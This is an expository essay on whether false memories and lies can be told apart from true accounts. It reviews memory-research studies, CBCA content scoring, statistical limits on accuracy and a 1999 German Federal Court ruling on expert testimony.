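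Bodily reactions are no more reliable as evidence of truth. Richard McNally and his colleagues recorded the heart rate, sweating and facial muscle activity of people who believed that aliens had abducted them. These people reacted to scripts of the abduction as strongly as to scripts of presumably genuine traumas, such as the death of a loved one. Emotion, one of the criteria used in reality monitoring, is therefore a poor way to detect honest errors as well as lies.

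Researchers have recently begun using software to look for clues in style. *Linguistic properties of memory expression differentially relate to accuracy* (2025) analyses how 55 people described a visit to a haunted house. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Truth is in the words of the beholder*, the software sorts words into categories and produces scores, including "Authenticity", which measures how open or guarded a person sounds, and "Analytical Thinking", which measures formality. The researchers also tested how well people remembered the order of events. The style scores were related differently to the amount of detail people recalled and to their accuracy about the order, so a style that goes with a detailed account need not go with a correct one. Because everyone had been in the house, the study does not show how the software would score a description of a visit that never took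 place.

*Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time* (2025) is more optimistic. It accepts that true and false memories can be hard to tell apart but argues that they usually differ noticeably, mainly in that true memories bring back more of the past experience. It looks for these differences in the reasons people give for their recollections. This is close to Schooler's approach, since the students who had only read about the sign often justified their memory by mentioning its purpose or their own thoughts.

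### From group averages to one memory

Reviews of this research seem to contradict each other. *The Subjective Experience of Autobiographical Remembering* (2024) says that studies have found clear differences in how people experience true and false memories. Pérez-Mata and Diges write that no additional measure in the misinformation experiments, including confidence, reaction time and the quality of descriptions, has separated true from suggested items. Taken literally, their claim is too strong, because Schooler and colleagues did find differences in descriptions. The two reviews are compatible if the first is about average differences and the second is about telling individual memories apart.

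Bernstein and Loftus (2009), in *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False*, imagine a woman who testifies in detail, and with emotion, that her grandfather abused her and that she recovered the memory in therapy. True memories contain more sensory detail on average, but a court could not conclude from such detail that her memory is true, because suggestion and imagination can supply it too. They conclude that it may be virtually impossible to judge a particular memory reliably without independent corroboration, such as a medical record from the time of the alleged abuse.

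In Schooler's figures for the yield sign, hedging was a poor guide to whether a person had seen the sign. Eight of the 21 people who had not seen it hedged (38%), compared with eight of the 68 who had (12%). Hedges were three times as common among people who had not seen the sign, but half of the 16 people who hedged had really seen it. Another 13 people described a sign they had never seen without hedging.

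How likely a hedged description is to be false also depends on how many of the witnesses were misled. If equal numbers of people had described a real and a suggested sign, about three-quarters of the hedged descriptions would have been false. In the experiment, half were false, because people with true memories outnumbered those with false ones by more than three to one. An expert who examines a single witness seldom knows what proportion of witnesses were misled, and so could not calculate the probability that this witness is wrong, even with an accurate table of how often each feature occurs in true and false memories.

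Mentions of thinking were a stronger clue but a less common one. Six of the 21 people with a suggested memory mentioned their thoughts, against two of the 68 who had seen the sign. Someone who treated this as proof of suggestion would have been right about six people and wrong about two, and would have missed the other 15 people with a suggested memory.

Bernstein and Loftus also consider judging the person instead of the memory. Tests of suggestibility, imagination, dissociation and working memory have all shown some relationship with false memories, but the results are mixed, and some later studies failed to replicate them. Even a reliable test would show only that someone is prone to false memories, and such a person also has many true ones.

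Brain imaging has the same problem as the questionnaires. Studies with word lists have found more sensory activity in the brain for true memories than for false ones, as reality monitoring predicts. But these results are averages over many trials, and Bernstein and Loftus knew of no procedure that could classify a single memory. Pérez-Mata and Diges, writing 15 years later, knew of no study that had measured brain activity during an implanted memory of a whole event.

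## Can people who hear such an account tell that it is false?

Most people who judge a witness's account, such as police officers, social workers and jurors, listen and decide whether they believe it, without using a scoring system. They may notice things that a rater with a transcript misses, such as a hesitant voice or a look of surprise, so in principle they could judge more accurately. Researchers have tested this by presenting people with accounts of suggested events and asking whether the events really happened.

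### Professionals watching preschoolers

Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The effects of stereotypes and suggestions on preschoolers' reports*, had a man called Sam Stone visit preschool classes, where he greeted the children, walked around the room and waved goodbye. Before the visit, some children heard stories about how clumsy he was. Afterwards, an interviewer questioned these children four times, asking, for example, whether he had ripped a book on purpose or by accident.

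In a fifth interview, 46% of the three- and four-year-olds in this group reported without prompting that he had damaged a book or a teddy bear. When the interviewer gently challenged them, 21% still insisted that they had seen him do it. No child in a control group, which heard no stories and had no suggestive interviews, made such a claim unprompted.

Leichtman and Ceci then played recordings of three children from the misled group to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. The audiences knew that all three children had seen the same visit.

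| Child | What the child said about Sam Stone | Length | Credibility, according to the audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 3 | He threw things in the air, ripped a book, dirtied the bear and came with a second Sam Stone | 3 min 30 s | Highest |
| Boy, 5 | At first, that he only looked around; when prompted, that he ripped a book and painted ice cream on the bear | 1 min 50 s | Middle |
| Girl, 4 | He said hello, walked around and left | 1 min 10 s | Lowest |

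The audiences ranked the children in exactly the wrong order. They also rated the likelihood of four events, none of which had happened. They were fairly sure that Sam Stone had thrown something and ripped a book, undecided about the bear, and sceptical only about the second Sam Stone. On a combined measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.52.

The ranking followed the length of the accounts and the amount of sensory detail in them. Quantity of detail is also a CBCA criterion, and in the study of the monkey and the thief, it favoured the preschoolers' false stories. The audiences doubted only one claim, and they may have done so for a different reason. Leichtman and Ceci point out that the other two children mentioned only one Sam Stone, so the audiences could compare the stories, whereas most people judging an allegation have only one.

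Three children are too few to support a general conclusion, and Leichtman and Ceci chose the recordings to show the range of answers rather than at random. All four events were false, so the ratings could not show whether the audiences would have recognised a true one. The result was the same when more than 1,500 psychiatrists, social workers and clinical psychologists watched the recordings, but they were still judging only three children.

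Better evidence comes from recordings of ten children in a 1994 study that Ceci led, in which interviewers repeatedly asked about fictitious events over 12 weeks. Professionals could not tell these children's accurate accounts from the inaccurate ones, and as many scored reliably below chance as above it. Leichtman and Ceci also cite a 1993 study by Horner, Guyer and Kalter, in which clinical psychologists and social workers estimated the probability that a child had been abused. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 1, so at least some of them must have been badly wrong.

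### Videos of true and implanted memories

Leichtman and Ceci could not rule out that the children in those recordings were going along with the interviewer. Studies of adults come closer to testing whether people can detect sincere errors. In 2002, Campbell and Porter showed people videos of adults describing emotional childhood events, some real and some falsely remembered. *Do False Memories Look Real* (Shaw, 2020) reports that viewers correctly identified 60% of the false memories and 53% of the true ones, where guessing would give 50%.

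Shaw's two studies used videos from her earlier experiment on false memories of crime. She chose eight of its 60 participants, four men and four women. Each described one real event from early adolescence, such as a parent's death or an injury that needed stitches, and one implanted event. Four of the implanted events were assaults, and the others were animal attacks or the loss of a large sum of money. All eight implanted accounts also count as false memories in the stricter recoding by Wade and her colleagues, so the speakers probably remembered the events rather than merely accepted that they had happened.

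Each viewer watched one speaker describe both events, each for about ten minutes. Shaw told the viewers that all, some or none of the accounts might be real, and asked after each video whether the event had happened. Study 1 had 124 viewers at a Canadian university. Study 2 had 82 viewers at a British university, and Shaw randomly assigned them to watch the videos normally, watch them without sound, or only listen.

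| Viewers | True memories judged true | False memories judged false | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, emotional events (64) | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Study 1, crimes (60) | 53% | 55% | 54% |
| **Study 1, everyone (124)** | **61%** | **57%** | **59%** |
| Study 2, picture and sound (32) | 63% | 53% | 58% |
| Study 2, picture only (22) | 68% | 45% | 57% |
| Study 2, sound only (28) | 61% | 32% | 46% |
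| **Study 2, everyone (82)** | **63%** | **44%** | **54%** |

The last column combines the other two. The article's abstract gives 61% and 53% as the accuracy for false memories in Study 1, but these are the figures for true memories. The article also reverses the sizes of the two groups in Study 1. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of viewers only with the sizes shown here.

Shaw concludes that people are no better than chance at recognising false memories. That is a reasonable summary of the results for the false memories alone, although by her own measure Study 1 supported it only weakly. It is too strong for Study 1 as a whole, where viewers made 147 correct judgements out of 248. If the judgements were independent, guessing would produce a result that far from half less than 1% of the time. The viewers seem to have been slightly able to tell true accounts from false ones, at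 least for these eight speakers.

Their 59% is also about the accuracy expected from a total CBCA score with adults' lies. Vrij and colleagues report an effect of 0.55 for adults, which corresponds to about 61% by the same arithmetic as before. The comparison is rough because the speakers and the kinds of false statement differ, but it doesn't suggest that listeners do better than raters.

People who saw video did about equally well in both studies. The lower accuracy in Study 2 came mainly from people who only listened, who judged 19 of the 28 false memories to be true. This could matter for recorded telephone calls or audio interviews. But guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, and Shaw found no significant link between the type of recording and accuracy. She calls for a larger study.

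After both videos, Shaw told the viewers that exactly one of the memories was false and asked them to pick it. This should have been easier, because they could compare two accounts from the same person. In Study 1, 65% chose correctly, well above chance, but in Study 2 only 32% did, well below chance.

The second result is hard to explain. When the viewers in Study 2 judged the videos one at a time, six more of them got both memories right than got both wrong. Yet when they had to choose which of the two memories was false, more than two-thirds picked the true one. Until someone repeats the experiment, it would be unwise to conclude that comparing memories either helps or misleads viewers. Investigators can seldom make this comparison anyway, since they would need to know in advance that one of two memories was false.

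Knowing what to look for did not clearly help either. Shaw gave viewers a list of cues and asked which they had used. In Study 1, people who relied on verbal cues were slightly more accurate, but in Study 2 they were not. Campbell and Porter had found that accurate judges used more cues, especially non-verbal ones. Shaw also cites evidence from their study that educational material about false memories can worsen people's judgements. Most of the viewers in Study 2 had taken a course on memory, and the group that saw and heard the videos did no better than the mostly untrained viewers in Study 1.

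Shaw selected speakers whose true and false accounts were of similar length, so that viewers could not rely on length. Implanted memories are often shorter and less detailed than real ones, so her selection probably excluded many of the false accounts that viewers would have found easiest to reject. The results apply to fairly convincing false memories, judged mostly by students. Eight speakers are also too few to show how much viewers' accuracy varies between speakers.

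Observers may be better at judging whether a person is remembering at all. According to Drouin and colleagues, Wade's team also asked laypeople to judge transcripts from the crime experiment. Their judgements of who was remembering matched the stricter coding more closely than they matched Shaw and Porter's coding. Listeners can therefore notice when someone is only speculating, which helps when the speaker has a false belief but not when she has a vivid false memory.

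### Mock jurors and the lost-in-the-mall transcripts

The largest study of this kind used transcripts. Murphy and colleagues recruited 1,006 Irish adults online as mock jurors and gave them extracts from the second interviews in their replication of the mall study. Each person read one extract about a true event and one about the false event, from different speakers. The researchers did not warn the mock jurors that some of the memories might be false, because a real jury would get no such warning.

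For each extract, the jurors answered yes or no to three questions: whether the event happened, whether the speaker remembered it, and whether the speaker believed it happened. The table shows how often they said yes for the false event. It groups the extracts first by what the speakers had said about their memories and then by how the researchers had coded them.

| Extracts about the false event | Event happened | Speaker remembers it | Speaker believes it happened |
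|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker reported a memory | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Speaker reported only a belief | 60% | 34% | 80% |
| Speaker reported neither | 58% | 35% | 64% |
| Coded as a full memory | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| Coded as a partial memory | 63% | 50% | 86% |
| Coded as no memory | 56% | 31% | 69% |

Murphy and colleagues conclude that the false memories generally appear convincing to outsiders. Jurors believed in the event 70% of the time when the speaker reported remembering it, but also 58% of the time when the speaker neither remembered it nor believed in it. The difference of about 12 percentage points is statistically significant but small, so the 70% figure supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

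Several things other than the speaker's memory could have persuaded the jurors. Getting lost in a shop is a common childhood experience. The extracts also included the interviewer's questions, and in the published example the interviewer presents the event as a fact by calling it "the time that you got lost in Market Cross Shopping Center". Some speakers may also have been describing a real occasion, as Andrews and Brewin suspect.

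The jurors did not find the accounts especially vivid. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated those from people who reported a memory an average of 39 for clarity and 42 for detail. They seem to have believed many of the accounts, despite the thin descriptions, because the event was plausible. People might be more sceptical of an implanted memory of an unusual event, such as a hot air balloon ride.

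The published results cover only the false event, so they do not show whether the jurors could tell true accounts from false ones. The jurors would have shown some ability to do so if they had believed 90% of the true accounts, but almost none if they had believed 60%.

Jurors also thought that the speaker in an extract was remembering the event in 39% of cases, but only 12% of these speakers said they remembered it. Drouin and colleagues therefore warn courts that an observer may conclude that a witness's memory is genuine even when the witness herself doubts it.

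### Judging the event and judging the speaker

None of these experiments asked directly whether the speaker was honest. The mock-jury study came closest by asking whether the speaker believed in the event, since a person who believes what she says is sincere. The answers show that the jurors judged the truth of an account separately from the speaker's sincerity. For accounts coded as full memories, 90% thought the speaker believed in the event but only 70% thought it had happened, so at least 20% must have thought the speaker was sincere but wrong. For partial memories, the figure was at least 23%.

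The jurors were right that most of these speakers were sincere, but they had little reason to suspect anyone of lying about getting lost in a shop. Jurors who answered "no" to the question about belief were also not necessarily accusing the speaker of lying, since many speakers said they could not remember the event. If the secretary accuses the caretaker of theft, her listeners have to consider whether she has a motive to lie, and they may be less willing to assume an honest mistake.

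In the video studies, Shaw asked viewers only whether the event had happened. She argues that this is realistic, because police officers and lawyers ask the same question and rarely ask whether an account is a false memory. But she accepts that some viewers may have thought the question was about lying. Some of the cues she gave them also came from research on deception.

A viewer who found no signs of lying and concluded that the event had happened would have been right that the speaker was sincere but wrong about the event. Bernstein and Loftus describe ways to catch a deliberate liar, such as checking whether the person has lied before or setting a trap, since one lie tends to require others. These methods might expose the secretary if she had taken the cash box herself, but not if she sincerely remembered seeing the caretaker take it.

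## Why do content scores not show whether a false statement is a mistake or a lie?

A content score measures only the secretary's words, whereas a trap tests whether she has something to hide. Her beliefs affect the score only if they go along with a difference in what she has to describe or how she chooses to describe it.

Köhnken, Manzanero and Scott (2015), in *Statement validity assessment*, write that the hypothesis behind CBCA does not separate deliberate lies from false memories. Köhnken is one of the method's founders. The hypothesis contrasts people who remember an event with people who invent one, and has no separate category for people who remember an event that never happened.

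### What shapes the wording of a statement

At least four things affect a statement's score: what the speaker draws on (such as a memory, an imagined scene or a general idea of how thefts happen), her skill with words, how well she knows the setting or kind of event, and how she wants to appear.

Belief is not on this list, so if two speakers had the same material, skill, knowledge and aims, we would expect their transcripts to score alike, even if only one of them believed what she said. Belief normally goes along with better material, because people usually believe what they remember about their own past. Suggestion weakens that connection. A student with a full false memory of the slime prank can describe a classroom, a teacher and a punishment, much like a student who really played the prank.

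Liars can also draw on real memories. In *True and intentionally fabricated memories*, participants described true and made-up memories of everyday events, and they produced the made-up ones by recalling true memories and "editing" them. If the secretary took the cash box, she would remember its weight, the empty corridor and the coins on the stairs, and would only have to put the caretaker in her own place. Nearly every detail that raises her score would come from a real memory.

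People in that study still found their true memories more vivid than the edited ones, and the language of the edited ones showed signs of greater mental effort. But these are differences between lies and truth. To separate lies from mistakes, a feature has to differ between the two kinds of false statement, and the best-documented features are unlikely to.

*Differences Between True and False Autobiographical Memories: A Scoping Review* (2023) covers 24 studies that compared true memories with false ones. Of the 70 statement features these studies examined, only three showed robust differences, and all three measure how much a person says: the number of words, the number of separate ideas and the amount of detail. Amount of detail is also the criterion with the most support in research on lies. According to Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 80% of the studies in a 2005 review found more details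 in true accounts than in false ones, and most of the false accounts were deliberate inventions. A short account with little detail is therefore weak evidence that the event did not happen, and even weaker evidence about whether the speaker knows that it did not.

The scoping review also found robust differences in the confidence, vividness and remembered sounds that people report for their own memories. Like the questionnaire ratings in Los Angeles, these reports help only if the speaker answers honestly.

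### How familiarity raises the score

The clearest evidence that scores reflect the material a speaker can draw on, whatever its source, comes from research on familiar events. In 2004, Kathy Pezdek and her colleagues had two trained raters score children's descriptions of a painful and invasive bladder examination. Children who had been through it more than once averaged 10.67 on CBCA, compared with 7.68 for those who had been through it once. A third group, who had only had a different examination, averaged 9.92. All the children described real events, so truthfulness cannot explain the gap of about three points between the first two groups. But the researchers could not choose which children had the examination more than once, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

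A follow-up experiment removed that problem. Blandon-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception in Children*, studied 94 children aged 9 to 12 from a Los Angeles school. About half had an hour's lesson in sewing a button on a shirt, which few children that age know how to do. The next day, all the children did the same series of tasks with a different adult in a different room, except that only some of them sewed on a button.

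Two or three days later, the same adult asked each child to describe the session. She told those who had not sewn a button that she had forgotten to include this task, and asked them to describe it as if they had done it and not to reveal her mistake. Two forensic psychologists then scored what the children said about the button, marking each of 16 criteria as present or absent.

| | Average CBCA score | Average number of ideas recalled |
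|---|---|---|
| Had the sewing lesson | 5.12 | 8.77 |
| Had no lesson | 4.01 | 5.80 |
| Really sewed the button in the session | 4.81 | 7.69 |
| Only pretended to have done so | 4.32 | 6.91 |

The lesson raised the score by a statistically significant 1.1 points, while actually doing the task raised it by 0.5, which was not significant. Raters could not tell from the transcript where a child's knowledge came from, and a child who had practised the day before could describe threading the needle and knotting the thread whether or not she had done so in the session.

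Blandon-Gitlin and her co-authors conclude that familiarity affects scores more strongly than truth does. Their data firmly support an effect of familiarity, but not the claim that it is larger than the effect of truth. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of truth of about −0.2 to 1.2 points, so it could be as large as the effect of the lesson. The children were also pretending at an adult's request, which is much easier than lying to an adult.

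The children who pretended knew they were pretending. They rated the clarity of their memory at 1.68 out of 5, compared with 4.50 among those who had sewn the button. A child with a false memory would presumably give a higher rating than the children who pretended, so this result does not apply to sincere errors.

Familiarity probably helps both mistaken witnesses and liars. The secretary can describe the stairs and the office equally well whether she has imagined the theft or invented it. Köhnken and colleagues give the example of a child who describes the school in detail while alleging abuse there. They warn experts to apply CBCA only to the part of the statement about the alleged offence, since a lying child would have to make up only that part. This reduces the problem, but it would not have helped with the button, because the children had learned about the disputed act itself.

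Verbal and social skills have a similar effect. In *Will the truth come out?* (2002), Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues had children and students either tell the truth or lie about an incident in which somebody wiped a blackboard. Their CBCA scores were correlated with social skills, such as how closely they monitored their own behaviour. A socially skilled speaker has this advantage whether she is truthful, mistaken or lying.

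### The most that any scorer could achieve

If mistaken speakers and liars tend to produce similar texts, even a well-trained rater can't reliably tell them apart from the text alone.

Imagine every possible transcript, and let A be any collection of them, such as all transcripts in which the speaker admits to having forgotten something. Write M(A) for the probability that a mistaken speaker produces a transcript in A, and L(A) for the probability that a liar does. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any collection can give:

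TV = the maximum, over all collections A, of |L(A) − M(A)|

It is 0 if mistaken speakers and liars produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both groups.

Any method of judging transcripts amounts to choosing a collection A and calling everything in it a lie and everything else a mistake. Suppose that mistakes and lies are equally common. The method is right about a share L(A) of the lies and a share 1 − M(A) of the mistakes, so its overall accuracy is

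½ L(A) + ½ (1 − M(A)) = ½ + ½ (L(A) − M(A)) ≤ ½ + TV/2

For example, suppose that mistaken speakers and liars are equally common, that 50% of mistaken speakers and 30% of liars admit to forgetting something, and that their transcripts are otherwise indistinguishable. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' transcripts is then 0.2. The best possible rule is to call a speaker mistaken if she admits a gap and lying if she does not, and it is right 60% of the time. No expert or computer could do better from the transcript alone.

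If one kind of false statement is more common, a judge can beat this limit by always guessing that kind. With nine mistakes to every lie, a judge who always guesses "mistake" is right 90% of the time. The judge could do this without reading the transcript, because the accuracy comes only from knowing how common mistakes are.

Scoring a transcript cannot raise the limit on accuracy, because a score contains no information that was not in the transcript and usually loses some. The total variation distance (TV) between full transcripts of mistakes and lies is unknown, so nobody can calculate the limit for a perfect reader. But the published data can be used to estimate the limit for someone who uses only a total CBCA score.

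### A worked example

In the second experiment by Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, the average content score was 11.39 for true accounts, 9.58 for suggested ones and 10.62 for made-up ones, with standard errors of 0.37, 0.44 and 0.40. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of 51, the number of students, gives standard deviations of about 2.6, 3.1 and 2.9.

Suppose an expert receives statements of which half are true, a quarter are sincere mistakes and a quarter are lies. Suppose the scores of each kind follow a bell curve with the averages and standard deviations above, and the expert counts a score below 10 as low. The probability that a sincere mistake scores below 10 is Φ((10 − 9.58)/3.14), or 55%. The other two probabilities are calculated the same way, and Bayes' rule then gives the expert's revised estimates after seeing a score.

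| Kind of statement | Before scoring | Chance of scoring below 10 | After a score below 10 | After a score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 30% | 38% | 58% |
| Mistaken | 25% | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Lying | 25% | 41% | 26% | 24% |

A low score should make the expert more inclined to think that the speaker is mistaken. The probability that she is lying hardly changes whether she scores above or below 10, so these numbers don't support reading a low score as a sign of dishonesty.

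Suppose the expert already knows that the statement is false, perhaps because a camera shows the caretaker was elsewhere, and that mistakes and lies are equally likely. The best single cutoff, about 9.4, classifies 57% of the statements correctly. The mistaken students scored lower than those who made up their accounts, so the rule has to treat lower scores as honest mistakes and higher scores as lies. An expert would find it hard to argue in court that a witness's account scored too high to be an honest mistake.

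The example uses a made-up mix of statements, and its bell curves are an approximation, since raters scored from 0 to 32 and no student came near the top. Most importantly, the "mistaken" group includes 32 students who had only partial memories of the suggested task, and the "liars" had permission to pretend.

Changing the last two assumptions makes the score less useful. Among the 19 students with full memories, the gap between suggested and made-up accounts was about 0.8 points instead of 1.0, which lowers the best accuracy to about 55%. Real liars would probably hold back more than the students who were pretending. If they scored 0.55 standard deviations below truth tellers, the average gap for adults in earlier research, their mean score would be about 9.9, and the best cutoff would be right about 53% of the time. If they held back a little more, they would score lower than the mistaken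 speakers, and the rule would have to treat lower scores, rather than higher ones, as the sign of lying.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap between mistaken and made-up accounts runs from about −0.1 to 2.2 points, so even within the experiment it is not certain which kind scores higher. If the gap were 2.2 points, a cutoff score would still classify accounts correctly only about 64% of the time.

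### Do honest people admit what liars hide?

There is a good argument that this analysis is too pessimistic. Most experts who say that CBCA cannot detect false memories mean that such memories resemble true ones. But if sincere errors resemble true statements and lies do not, then sincere errors must differ from lies. If other evidence has shown that a statement is false, a high score would then be a reason to think the speaker honest.

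The argument is valid but of little practical help. If sincere errors scored the same as true statements and lies scored 0.55 standard deviations lower, the best cutoff would correctly classify about 61% of false statements as errors or lies. It would treat low scores as signs of lying, the reverse of how the cutoff in the worked example treats them, and an expert cannot know which cutoff applies to a given witness.

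A better version of the argument concerns particular criteria. In 2014, Renate Volbert and Max Steller proposed a revised system that groups the criteria by the process behind them. Memory-related criteria, such as places, times and conversations, reflect a memory of a particular event. Liars also include them, because a story without them would sound incomplete, but do so less well. Script-deviant criteria, such as complications and unusual details, go beyond what people expect of such an event. Liars leave out strategic criteria, such as corrections and admitted gaps, to look honest, but sincerely mistaken people do not.

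*The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* tested whether people think this way. In the study, 135 people imagined an employee who will lose his job unless he can invent a convincing excuse for arriving late. They rated how including each of 24 criteria would affect their credibility, from −2 (strongly weaken it) to +2 (strongly strengthen it).

As the system predicts, all five script-deviant criteria had negative averages, from −0.27 for related external associations to −0.97 for unusual details. Seven of the nine strategic criteria also had negative averages. People most wanted to avoid raising doubts about their own character (−1.24) and describing how they had checked their memory against reality (−1.02). The averages for memory-related criteria were positive or close to zero.

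The exceptions show how much the ratings depend on the story. People thought that blaming themselves (+0.36) and excusing the accused (+0.44) would make them more credible, but the same two criteria had negative ratings in an earlier German study, in which participants imagined falsely accusing a neighbour of rape. The ratings also concern what people would do in an imaginary situation. A liar may know that a feature is useful but be unable to produce it, and she may not follow her own plan under questioning.

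The Los Angeles data allow a rough test of the system, though Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues did not group the criteria this way. The table shows the sums of their averages for all 51 students.

| Group of criteria | Maximum | True | Suggested | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement as a whole (logical structure, unstructured production, quantity of details) | 6 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Memory-related (context, interactions, conversation, mental states) | 10 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
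| Script-deviant (complications, unusual and superfluous details, associations) | 8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Strategic (corrections, admitted gaps, doubts) | 6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

As the system predicts, scores on the strategic criteria were highest for students who were sincerely mistaken and lowest for those making things up. Nearly all of that difference came from admitted gaps in memory. But the mistaken students scored two points lower on the criteria for the statement as a whole, mostly because their accounts were less logical and followed a less natural order. These opposite differences partly cancel out in the total score, which is why it separates the two groups so poorly.

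Single criteria did much better. Over all 51 students, admitted gaps averaged 1.66 in suggested accounts and 0.89 in made-up ones. On a scale from 0 to 2, averages can differ by 0.76 only if, at some cut-off, the shares of the two groups scoring above it differ by at least half of that, or 0.38. By the formula above, a rule using that cut-off would have been right at least 69% of the time. Logical structure averaged 0.79 in suggested accounts and 1.70 in made-up ones, and the same reasoning gives at least 73%, though here the honest accounts tended to be the less logical ones.

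These figures are well above 57%, and they show that a transcript can contain information about whether a false statement is a mistake or a lie. They are probably too high for any real case, because they come from picking the best of 15 criteria after seeing the results, in the same 51 people. The interviewer's pressure to remember the suggested task, and the practice students had before making up an account, probably widened both differences.

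Lies may also lose their advantage over false memories in logical structure when the false memories are rich. The slime experiment had no made-up accounts, but its full false memories were almost as logical as the true ones, so an orderly lie could hardly have stood out from them. Admitted gaps in memory are therefore the more promising criterion, but their value depends on whether liars choose to claim such gaps too.

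### Liars who know the criteria

Saying "I can't remember if he had his coat on" takes no imagination. A liar who learns that honest people admit such gaps can easily copy them, and many liars may not need to learn it. Participants in the study of imaginary excuses gave admitting a lack of memory an average rating of only −0.21. With a standard deviation of 1.14, many of them must have thought it would do no harm or would even help. The study also suggests that liars may see gaps as an advantage when the event supposedly happened years ago, since everybody knows that memories fade. Allegations about distant childhood events are also the ones in which a false memory is a serious possibility.

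In the 2002 blackboard experiment, researchers taught some participants a few of the CBCA criteria before the interview. The participants were aged 5 to 6, 10 to 11, or 14 to 15, or were university students. Truth tellers scored higher than liars who had not learned about CBCA, but not higher than liars who had. *Let me inform you how to tell a convincing story* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar experiment with slightly different age groups. Learning about the criteria raised scores in every age group except the 6- to 8-year-olds, though truth tellers still scored higher than liars overall.

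The two results conflict on whether coaching removes the whole difference between truth and lies, but both show that speakers can raise their scores on purpose. Neither experiment included people with false memories, so they are only indirect evidence about the difference between mistakes and lies. In the extreme case where a third of liars imitated mistaken speakers perfectly, the total variation distance (TV) would shrink by a third. For admitted gaps, it would fall from 0.38 to 0.25, and accuracy would fall from 69% to 63%.

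Complications and unusual details seem harder to fake, even with coaching, because liars have no real event to take them from. People with false memories often have the same problem, and the full false memories of the slime prank contained almost no complications. These criteria may therefore help to show that an event did not happen, but the criteria that could reveal a liar's intentions are the easiest to imitate.

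For these reasons, content scores cannot reliably show whether a false statement is a mistake or a lie. They might still separate a group of unprepared liars from a group of people who half-remember a suggested event, if a researcher first worked out which criteria to use and which group should score higher on each. The scores help least in telling a witness with a vivid false memory from a liar who has altered a real one, since both can describe the stairs, the coins and the caretaker's overalls, and both can admit that they don't remember his coat.

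## How do forensic experts test for honest error when content cannot settle it?

A transcript of the secretary's statement does not show who first suggested that the caretaker took the cash box. To find out, an expert has to examine how the statement came about. This is part of statement validity assessment (SVA), the wider procedure that includes CBCA. The expert lists the ways the witness could have come to make the statement without having experienced the event, then tries to rule out each one.

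### Rival explanations

According to Köhnken and colleagues, the expert draws up this list after reading the case file and before interviewing the witness, because the explanations determine which methods she needs. The psychologists David Raskin and Phillip Esplin published an early list in 1991. It covered children who name the wrong offender, add false details to a true story, give in to pressure, lie for their own or someone else's benefit, or fantasise because of psychological problems. Critics objected that it left out honest error. Köhnken and colleagues include honest error and recommend a different method for each kind of explanation. The table applies their scheme to the secretary.

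| Explanation | In the secretary's case | What the expert examines |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | She took the box herself, or has a grudge | Content (CBCA), consistency between statements, her ability to make up such a story |
| Suggestion | Her colleagues led her to believe she saw it | How the statement began and changed, and earlier interviews |
| Transfer | She saw something similar on another day | Similar experiences in her past |
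| Mistake about a real event | She saw another man in overalls | Distance, light, attention and the time since the event |
| Inability to testify reliably | An illness affects her memory | Mental abilities and medical history |

CBCA helps experts detect only invented accounts. To test for suggestion, they ask when the witness first spoke about the event, what prompted her, whom she told and in what words. They also ask how the listeners reacted, how her account changed afterwards, and whether therapy or hypnosis came before it.

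These questions can sometimes rule out suggestion, for example if the witness gave her account before anyone else suspected anything, but they can seldom prove that suggestion took place. If a child first mentions abuse in therapy, or in reply to an adult who already suspects it, Köhnken and colleagues say that only a verbatim record would show who contributed what. Such records rarely exist, and without one the expert cannot rule out suggestion.

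### The German ruling of 1999

In 1998, a regional court in Ansbach, Bavaria, sentenced a man to six and a half years in prison for sexually abusing his adopted daughter. The 14-year-old said the abuse had gone on for eight years, and a psychologist had judged her statement credible. The defence criticised the psychologist's methods in detail and asked for a second expert, but the regional court refused. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1999), then consulted two psychologists, Klaus Fiedler and Max Steller, who had helped compile the CBCA list. The court overturned the conviction and ordered a new trial.

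The judgment set minimum standards for such reports. An expert must first assume that the statement is untrue (the court called this the null hypothesis) and give up that assumption only when it no longer fits the facts. She must also form specific hypotheses about how an untrue statement could have arisen, but only those that seem realistic in the case.

The psychologist in Ansbach had considered lying and suggestion, but not that the girl might have suffered real assaults, unknowingly filled gaps in her memory, and so accused her adoptive father of more than he had done. The BGH thought this possibility should be tested because the girl's descriptions contained little detail, some of the events had happened years earlier, and she had already told several adults about them, including her grandmother, Jehovah's Witnesses, the police and a judge.

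The court accepted the CBCA criteria as evidence against deliberate lying but ruled out any minimum score. It found them unsuitable for telling true statements from suggested ones, since someone who believes a suggestion has nothing to invent or hide, and said there was no empirical evidence that the two differ in quality. Later experiments with adults make that last claim look too sweeping, but it remains sensible not to use the criteria for this purpose in individual cases.

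The judges also relied on a statistical argument from Fiedler. Each criterion alone is only slightly better than chance, but errors tend to cancel out when an expert combines many criteria. This works less well when the errors are correlated. If each of *k* criteria has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*). With 19 criteria and independent errors, this is about 5% of σ². With a modest correlation of 0.2, it is 24%, and adding more criteria could never bring it below 20%. CBCA errors probably do correlate, because a fluent speaker or someone who knows the setting well will do better on many criteria. Suggestion can also produce correlated errors, since one vividly imagined scene can supply places, conversations and feelings together.

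The BGH called tracing the origin of a statement a central step in the analysis when suggestion is possible. If the witness is a young child, the expert should consider what the child told parents, teachers and others. She should ask the prosecutor or the court to question these people rather than question them privately herself.

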